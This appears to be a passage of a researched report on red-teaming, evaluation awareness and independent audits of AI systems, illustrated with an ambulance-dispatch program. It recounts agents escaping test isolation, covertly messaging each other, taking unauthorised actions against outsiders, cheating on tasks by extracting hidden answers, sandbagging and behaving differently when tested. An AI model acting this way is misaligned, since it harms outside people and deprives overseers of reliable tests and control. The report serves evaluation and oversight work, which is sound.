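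A bigger difficulty is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Teams with similar training and tools tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. This makes the overlap between the teams' findings too large, so the estimated number of flaws is too low.

Suppose the program has 60 flaws. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the 20 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding each of the 40 hard ones. On average, each team finds 20 flaws, about 13 of which the other team also finds. The formula gives a total of about 30, which suggests that 3 or 4 flaws remain unfound, when the true number is about 33.

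The service can reduce this error by choosing teams that work differently, such as one of paramedics and one of software testers. It shouldn't assign them separate parts of the system, because that would shrink the overlap and make the estimate too high. If neither team includes a Portuguese speaker, the estimate will leave out flaws that appear only in Portuguese. When two similar teams have searched the same parts of the system, it is best to treat 5 as a minimum.

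### How much effort it takes to defeat safeguards

For deliberate misuse, testers can measure how much time or money an attacker would need. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that no system is unbreakable, so the practical aim is to make an attack take more time or money than it is worth.

The AI Security Institute has found general ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but finding them is getting harder for some models and some kinds of request. For biological misuse, the expert time needed rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. The six hours for GPT-5.5 are consistent with that.

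Several hours is still not long for a determined attacker, and the time needed depends on the experts' tools. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute described an automated method that works against the best-defended systems. Protection also varies between companies. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those of Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model.

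Expert time is not a useful measure of accidental failures, because a caller can cause one by happening to use the wrong words, without having any expertise or spending any money.

### When the test does the harm

If a red team's invented calls reach the live dispatch desk, a real ambulance will drive to an address where nobody is ill. The risk is greater with AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. In the summer of 2026, several tests of agents affected outside people and organisations.

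In the best-known case, OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test in July through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, and that the agents also touched four accounts on outside services. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, OpenAI said agents had been leaving each other messages in an internal database, and found another way to communicate after researchers removed it.

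In other cases, the model did not have to escape because the test environment was open by mistake. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three in which models had reached real systems from environments run by other companies. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the invented name of a target matched that of a real website, and the model broke into the real site. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to one fault in one test scenario. Meta has also disclosed incidents involving its coding model.

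The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident in AISI's own testing. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

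AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, and had not told them what was off limits. In some runs, a setup error also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by the intended route. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. It can't yet say how likely the behaviour would be in other settings, or to what extent the agents thought the exercise was fictional.

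These cases suggest that before a test, someone should check the isolation by trying to reach the outside world from inside the test environment, and should confirm that no name or address invented for the test is real. Three US agencies published guidance in October that recommends blocking all network connections except those on an approved list, and routing the approved ones through a monitored gateway. The Vanguard USA summarises the guidance in *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

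Testers have to repeat the check for each more capable model. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network was a target rather than a container, but the speed surprised its builders, and people who build containers could misjudge a model's abilities just as badly.

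Someone also has to monitor the test while it runs. AISI stopped everything within about an hour of its first alert on 28 July, but the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring because the exercise had no monitoring of its own.

A stop procedure should name who can end the test and what triggers a stop, including a monitoring failure. The US guidance adds that operators should preserve the evidence and check every layer of containment before restarting. The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs the exercises. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes.

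Finally, the tester needs a plan for notifying outsiders. AISI notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. Customers need notice too. SC Media's commentator recommends that buyers ask whether an evaluator could identify the affected tests if it discovered a fault months later. The evaluator can do that only if it has recorded how it configured each run.

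Stricter isolation can lead testers to underestimate an agent, because without internet access it may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. The choice is easy for the ambulance service, which can test on a copy of the program with no connection to dispatch and lose very little realism.

### What a report must state

Developers publish very different amounts about their red-teaming. In half of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, the public saw specific examples of harmful behaviour. One developer released all 38,961 of its testers' attacks. No exercise came with its full cost. For a reader to judge an exercise, the report should state:

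- the version tested, and which safeguards were on
- the threat model, including what the imagined attacker or user could do
- who was on the team, who employed them, and how much time, money and access they had
- the goals set beforehand, and whether the team met them
- the number of flaws at each level of severity, and which ones the developer has repaired and retested
- any other evaluations of the same version
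- the areas the team knowingly left out
- any harm or near miss during the test

The omissions matter because readers tend to assume that anything a report doesn't mention is safe. If the ambulance service's team tested only calls in English, a neighbouring service with many Portuguese speakers needs to know that.

A developer can reasonably withhold details that could help an attacker, but secrecy about the method is harder to justify. Semafor's *View* reports that the White House does not plan to publish details of its framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of leading models, and that critics contrasted this with the open testing of cars and medicines. The columnist replies that there is little settled method to publish yet, and that some of it may have strategic value. Even if both points are right, the government could still state which versions it tested and whether developers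 fixed the problems it found.

### Is it mostly for show?

Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater". All six exercises they studied found problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Developers often said too little about their fixes for outsiders to judge them. Of the 104 papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with risks whose seriousness people dispute, such as offensive language, and not with agreed harms such as leaking private data. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents of 2026 were a stunt to advertise powerful models. That seems unlikely for AISI, which has no model to sell and published an account of its own mistakes.

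But Feffer and colleagues also found that in every exercise, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Some of the flaws were fixed, as in Microsoft's video application. In another case, researchers showed that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data. They published their paper 90 days after first telling OpenAI, which made this less likely only after publication. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that companies try to fix what his team reports and then report back.

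The 40-fold rise in expert time is the best sign that defences can improve, but it covers only one kind of misuse and two models, and nobody has shown how much of it came from red-teaming. The criticism that red-teaming is theatre is fair when the scope and repairs remain secret, but much less convincing when the team reports specific flaws and gets to retest them. The ambulance service could settle this question for its own program by committing in advance to delay the launch until retests confirm that every flaw of the highest severity has been fixed.

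## Systems that behave differently when tested

A test of a safety-critical AI system is informative only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in use. It might not, for three main reasons. The developer may have trained the system on the test cases, or adjusted it until it did well on the test without making it equally good elsewhere. The model may also detect signs that it is being tested and respond to them by behaving differently, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

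The main problems in testing narrow systems, such as a program that classifies X-ray images, are leaked test cases and tuning. An image classifier learns to match pictures to labels, which is unlikely to give it a concept of a test. A large language model learns from vast amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, so it may also recognize when it is being tested. An ambulance service that buys a ranking program built on such a model has to consider all three problems.

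### Test cases in the training data

Suppose 2,000 of the 2,995 calls in the ambulance service's test were also in the developer's training data. The program could rank those 2,000 correctly because it had memorised them. Only the other 995 show how it handles new calls, and 995 calls without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 330 rather than 1 in 1,000.

This problem, known as contamination, is hard to rule out when a developer gathers training text from the public internet. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro named well-known benchmarks when explaining why a transcript looked like a test. The model had evidently learned about those benchmarks, though that does not prove it had memorised their answers. The ambulance service can guard against contamination by testing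 on calls that arrived after training ended and withholding the transcripts from the developer.

### Tuning to the test: Volkswagen

The best-known case of tuning to a test involved ordinary software. Volkswagen and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

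A study with a different purpose exposed this fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT) wanted to use diesel cars sold in America to convince European legislators that low emissions were feasible, according to a timeline from West Virginia University's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019). It hired the university to measure three cars on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes how the team used portable equipment on varied routes in California and drove one car almost 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

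The road tests took place in spring 2013, but Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to the software until September 2015. The measurements showed that emissions were higher on the road than in the laboratory, but not why. ICCT later pointed out that diesel vehicles emit more on the road for many reasons, including engine calibration, poor maintenance and weak test procedures. Such a gap is enough to discredit the laboratory result, but proving that somebody cheated takes further investigation.

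AI developers can tune a system to a test without writing software to detect the test. A developer who tries many settings on the same calls and keeps the best gets a score that partly reflects luck. Language model developers also create new tests from misbehaviour they catch in live use, then work to improve the model's score on them. OpenAI warns that this could keep selecting for models that misbehave only when nobody is monitoring them.

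### Evidence that models recognise tests

The 2025 study gave nine language models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked them to tell which were which. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect accuracy scores 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools, where people scored 0.996. The models guessed "test" too often. Because they were asked to make this judgement, the study doesn't show how often a model considers the question unprompted.

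In work published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, looked for cases where a model recognises a test without being prompted to. They followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its training, before any safety training, and gave it tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of responses in which the model's written reasoning identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this part of the training included no such tests. On capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

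Those figures measure what the model wrote, not how it behaved. In many of the alignment tests, the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed similarly high over the same stretch of training. In a test that tempted the model to falsify logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in that training to 0.7% in the released model, while reasoning about oversight and rewards fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such reasoning down.

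Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared whether six models, acting as coding agents, respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from live use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

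The explanation seems to be what the models thought was being tested. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they concluded that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. In a separate experiment, telling the models that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially. The test cases only approximately matched the live cases, and six models are a small sample.

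A newer model may change its behaviour when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post, describes adding one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of runs in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls this work of a couple of days "very tentative", and the comparison comes from a single artificial task.

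### Who seems to be asking

Models can also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues published by the evaluation nonprofit Transluce in August 2026, gave Claude models identical tasks attributed to 280 different users. These were 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 other celebrities and 70 ordinary Americans. The models had to predict their own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate their chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer and respond to a borderline harmful request.

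The effects were small on average but larger for some individuals. With well-known people in AI, Claude's confidence in its predictions about its own behaviour fell by 1.4 percentage points, and its grades fell by 0.11 points out of 10. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5.0 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 also reported lower confidence with her than with ordinary users.

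Zhong and colleagues mostly measured answers to fixed questions, not performance on critical work, and found nothing obviously harmful. They also expanded only the tasks that had shown an effect in a pilot, so the results probably overstate how widespread such shifts are. Still, many safety tests use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on real ones. The written reasoning of the latest GPT and Claude models in the comparison referred to the user's identity or a test in less than 3% of cases, so reading it would rarely reveal the shift.

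### A score that depends on counting cheats

METR (2026) met a related problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

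| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting a cheat as a failure may understate what the model could do without cheating, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect the rate of cheating, so the results do not show how often GPT-5.6 Sol would cheat at work. Testers should at least choose the scoring rule before they see any results, and publish the score under the alternatives.

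### What a clean result is worth

The sample-size formula is valid only if the test cases represent real use. Suppose the ranking program recognises a share *r* of test calls as tests, perhaps because placeholders have replaced the callers' names, and ranks all of those correctly. If it fails on a share *p* of real calls, the testers will see a failure rate of (1 − *r*)*p*. After a test with no failures, they therefore have to divide the formula's upper limit on the failure rate by 1 − *r* to get the limit for real calls.

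An apparent limit of 1 in 1,000 is really 1 in 800 if the program recognises a fifth of the test calls, and 1 in 100 if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises them all, the test provides no evidence about real calls, however many test calls are made. The testers don't know what share of the calls the program recognises, and a model's written reasoning gives only a rough idea of it. The 95% confidence applies to calls like those in the test, but the service needs to know about the calls it will receive. If the program does worse in tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, the service could reject it even though it would have met the limit on real calls.

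### Making tests more like use

Making tests more realistic is the obvious remedy, but a setting that seems real to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. OpenAI says its more powerful models are better at noticing synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that seem designed to provoke misconduct, according to Infobae. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of this awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

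Tests should be realistic even for a model that cannot recognise them. The AI Security Institute found that the questions people ask about a system's identity are far more diverse than machine-generated ones, and that only 31% of people ask directly when the situation is ambiguous. A test made of direct questions would therefore miss most of the ways people raise the subject.

Replaying real conversations makes tests less artificial. AI Productivity's *OpenAI Reveals How It Catches Coding Agents Misbehaving in Production* describes how OpenAI takes an anonymised conversation, removes the original model's reply and has an unreleased model write a new one. However, the replay can't show how the user would have responded to the new reply. If the model uses tools, the tester also has to simulate their output, and OpenAI acknowledges that inconsistencies in this output can reveal to the model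 that it is being tested.

Comparing an AI system's behaviour in tests and in live use is the closest equivalent of measuring a Volkswagen's emissions on the road. OpenAI has started to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found. It also gave an internal model to a limited group of its staff and monitored how it behaved. OpenAI reports that the model showed unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed, so the company paused access until it had built new tests and strengthened the safeguards. Such evidence can only be collected once people are using the system, so the first users should be people whom a failure is unlikely to hurt.

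Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that testing environments can't be trusted alone. He says auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect them (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling random interactions doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems.

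Chiodo's method of sampling live use is better for measuring common failures, because it examines the system under the conditions in which people use it. Steinhardt's objection is strongest for rare and serious failures, because a random sample will probably miss them, and by the time one appears, someone may already have been hurt. Although sampling live use can correct a misleading test result, it doesn't replace a deliberate search for failures before release.

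Researchers can also examine a model's internals for signs that it recognizes a test without saying so, and auditors may get access for this purpose. One tool, an activation oracle, is a model trained to interpret another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment with two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. The oracle built from each model detected the other model's fixation but was poor at detecting its own. An oracle built from a model that hides its awareness of tests might be similarly poor at detecting that awareness. According to OpenAI, a model trained against such detectors may learn to evade them.

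### Is evaluation being lost?

OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned in an open statement, quoted by NPR, that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, agrees that it is hard to say whether evaluations are sufficient, but counts them among the industry's best evidence on safety. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research doubts that we can infer much from test results about how models behave in other settings. But he sees fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks are not doing so to pursue a longer-term goal.

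These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Selsam's warning concerns behaviour without oversight, and tests still provide good evidence on other questions. A model that breaks into a simulated network by legitimate means has shown that it has the skill to do so. A model that fails may lack the skill or may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). A clean safety result is also ambiguous, and probably becomes more so as models get better at recognising tests.

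METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably have noticed something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks an outside evaluator could not determine whether they had with a traditional test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

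## Independent audits: scope, access and independence

An audit can cover the developer's records, staff and decisions as well as the model, so it may reveal misbehaviour that testing the model alone would miss. Its value depends on what the auditor can examine, who pays for the work and who can change the report. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but on quite different terms.

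### An audit from start to finish

Suppose the ambulance service wants an independent audit of the ranking program before it signs a contract. The auditor starts with criteria, which are the statements it will check. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking them from laws, international standards, industry practice and the company's own commitments. For the ranking program, they might be:

- The program misses no more than 1 in 1,000 life-threatening calls.
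- The developer set that limit before it began testing.
- None of the test calls was in the training data.
- The developer tells the service about every update before installing it.

An auditor can check each of these, unlike a promise to "take safety seriously". The auditor may have to write criteria where none have been agreed, as is still the case for the most capable general-purpose models.

The auditor and the service then agree on the scope, which could be the model alone, the system around it, or the whole organisation that develops it. Brundage and colleagues favour the whole organisation, because an auditor can be right about one part and still give a misleading picture of the risk. They describe four ways this can happen. In the ambulance example, they might look like this:

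- The developer sells several versions of the program, and the auditor examines the best one.
- The auditor examines the program in March, and the developer changes a setting in April.
- The model ranks every call correctly, but the dispatcher's screen shows only the first 20.
- Handlers need a password to use the program, but anyone in the developer's office can alter the training data.

A service buying one program needs to know how the developer approves updates, though it hardly needs an audit of everything the developer does. The auditor's findings about the current version may not hold after the next update. If the developer built the program on another company's language model, the service also depends on how well that company has been audited.

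When gathering evidence, the auditor should choose its own methods instead of just confirming the developer's, and write down its questions, measures and pass marks before it sees any results. OpenAI says it lets outside laboratories test its models using their own methods. The developer should also agree not to train the program on the auditor's test calls. The auditor can hide distinctive text in the calls to help it detect later whether the developer trained on them.

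An auditor with limited time will check only a sample of the developer's records, but even a small random sample is likely to expose careless record-keeping. Suppose the developer claims that the program ranked all 2,995 test calls correctly. If 5% of the records behind that claim were wrong, an auditor who checked 59 of the records at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

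Checking 59 random records would probably not expose a lie. If the program failed on three calls and the developer altered those three records, the sample would have only about a 6% chance of including any of them. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to check nearly 1,900 records. If the developer picked the 59 records, checking them would show almost nothing. The auditor would do better to get the original calls and their correct ranks from the ambulance service and run the whole test again.

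The developer then reads a draft and points out factual errors. This helps because the auditor may have misread a log or missed a document, but it also gives the developer a chance to soften the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would limit the developer's comments to set points in the process and document its objections, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them.

METR (2026) came close to this when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with the danger of AI automating research. It published its original review and an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Each had an appendix explaining the review process and how the two versions differed. The terms for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol were worse, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR disclosed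 this at the top of the post, so readers could at least take it into account.

The final report should state the auditor's conclusion, reasoning and confidence, and what the auditor could not examine. An auditor who never saw the ranking program's training data, for example, shouldn't report that the test calls were absent from it. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count that against the company, as auditors do in other fields. Readers can also expect too much from an audit. Many people believe that a clean financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, but financial auditors don't promise that.

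The company's board and executives should get the full report, and a regulator should too in some cases. The public may get a summary or a redacted copy.

An audit's conclusions also need an expiry rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one changes materially. They would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, releases and incidents as they happen, and live behaviour continuously. If the ambulance developer installed a new model, the finding on its failure rate would lapse at once, but the findings on how the developer approves updates might still hold. At the end of 2025, outside assessments of leading models were still one-off exercises.

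### What each kind of access adds

At the time, most outside evaluators of leading models could only send inputs and read the outputs. With that access, an auditor could submit its own calls to the ranking program and count the mistakes. It could also find dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model if they showed up in standard tests. If the auditor found none, its prompts might have failed to bring them out, or the model might be sandbagging.

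Some evaluators get slightly more. OpenAI let METR read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited written reasoning and test a version without the usual guardrails.

Access to internals includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal activity as it produces an answer, and the data and logs from its training. The auditor can use these to look for signs of deliberate underperformance, or train the model further to see whether it shows abilities that ordinary prompts missed. The auditor can also check that the model it examined is the one people are using. In the ambulance example, the auditor could check whether the developer had included the test calls in the training data.

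Staff can tell an auditor things that nobody wrote down. For example, an engineer could explain why the developer removed 150 calls before the test, and mention that two colleagues had objected. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents is as unhelpful as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Few auditors could afford that for a company the size of OpenAI.

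Auditors with deeper access could leak trade secrets or have a copy of the model stolen from them. Companies already handle similar risks in mergers. They let selected people study a rival's confidential records in an isolated room or computer system, and keep those people out of decisions that could exploit what they learn. An AI developer can also lend auditors monitored laptops or require them to work on its premises.

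The auditor also has to keep its test questions secret from the developer. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested software that protects both sides' secrets during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems that were not in production use.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much confidence an audit can support. The costs are their own very uncertain estimates.

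| Level | Time and access | What the auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; outputs, some documents and key staff | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The system has abilities that take more skill to bring out, or staff ignore the written policies | $300,000 to $600,000 |
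| AAL-2 | At least several months; some internals, logs and staff from several departments | The company's own tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release procedure | There are problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, or the company has hidden something for a long time | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; all models, and authority to examine any decision | The company has carried out no secret training above an agreed size | The company has tampered with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
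| AAL-4 | Continuous; also hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The company has kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Someone has invented a way to cheat that nobody foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor still relies heavily on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on its models' sabotage risk among the first audits at this level. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for leading general-purpose models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

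An AAL-2 auditor checks most claims directly, which is enough to catch carelessness or a company that published only its best results. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, the auditor also has to consider that the company may be lying, so it can't rely on documents the company could have falsified. For example, the auditor has to account for how the company used its computing power to rule out a secret training run.

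The top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, are not yet feasible, mainly because nobody has a reliable way to do such accounting across a large developer's computers. An AAL-3 auditor would want cryptographic evidence of how the company trained each model, and automatic monitoring that detects undisclosed changes. For AAL-4, the company's hardware would have to produce proof of what it had run, and auditors would take samples of it apart to look for tampering. Several independent teams would repeat the work.

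AAL-3 audits also face organisational obstacles, because the auditor must be able to examine any system and interview anyone relevant, and someone other than the company must pay. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. More auditing could bring those organisations more work, which is a reason for some caution about the recommended minimum. The levels are useful even if one rejects that minimum, because they require an auditor to state what it took on trust.

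### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

An auditor that gets most of its income from a few large clients has a strong reason not to upset them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can follow. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Leading AI developers are so few that an auditor specialising in them might be unable to meet such a limit. With five clients paying equal fees, it would get 20% of its fees from each.

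They propose several other safeguards. Lead auditors should own no direct stake in the company they audit, and people should wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Payment should not depend on the findings, but they argue that this alone is too weak because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They wanted to see progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors.

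Refusing payment does not make an auditor fully independent. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, but it still depends on developers for access and computing credits. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that this dependence gives it an incentive to keep relations cordial. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questions METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

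An auditor who works inside the company may also lose some detachment. Chiodo imagines auditors who have a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The comparison's weakest point is that regulators place the bank examiners, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

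### AEF-1 and the four days

Evaluators have tried to agree on minimum terms among themselves. Several have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard associated with the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. An evaluator that follows it answers a list of questions about the conditions it worked under and its conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.

One such disclosure came from SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology. AEF-1 notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its assessment.

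Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, says outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, says AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they must be.

AEF-1 can't force a company to allow more time, but it did let the public find out how little time SecureBio had. A release report that only named SecureBio as an evaluator would not have included that information.

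### Inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The outside inquiry into OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed how hard it is to investigate a large developer quickly. Three researchers, two of them from METR, had two days on site at first and six in all. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. They called the agents' judgement and reliability significantly worse than a human researcher's, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, which reports this, doubts that the study was complete. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the admissions about the agents come from the researchers.

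Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that evaluators from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, so Accenture can evaluate other developers too.

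Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to encourage other companies to use Anthropic's AI tools, and NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said in a published letter that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture doesn't meet that condition if its other work for Anthropic counts as significant.

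METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which began in October, avoids this problem because METR covers its own costs. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Other METR researchers cannot see the team's work, even if they have their own projects with Anthropic.

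NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so the terms seem to have improved during negotiations.

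Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with these other evaluators were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so Accenture may not yet have everything the September announcement described.

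OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out what each will do:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and error. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.
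- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
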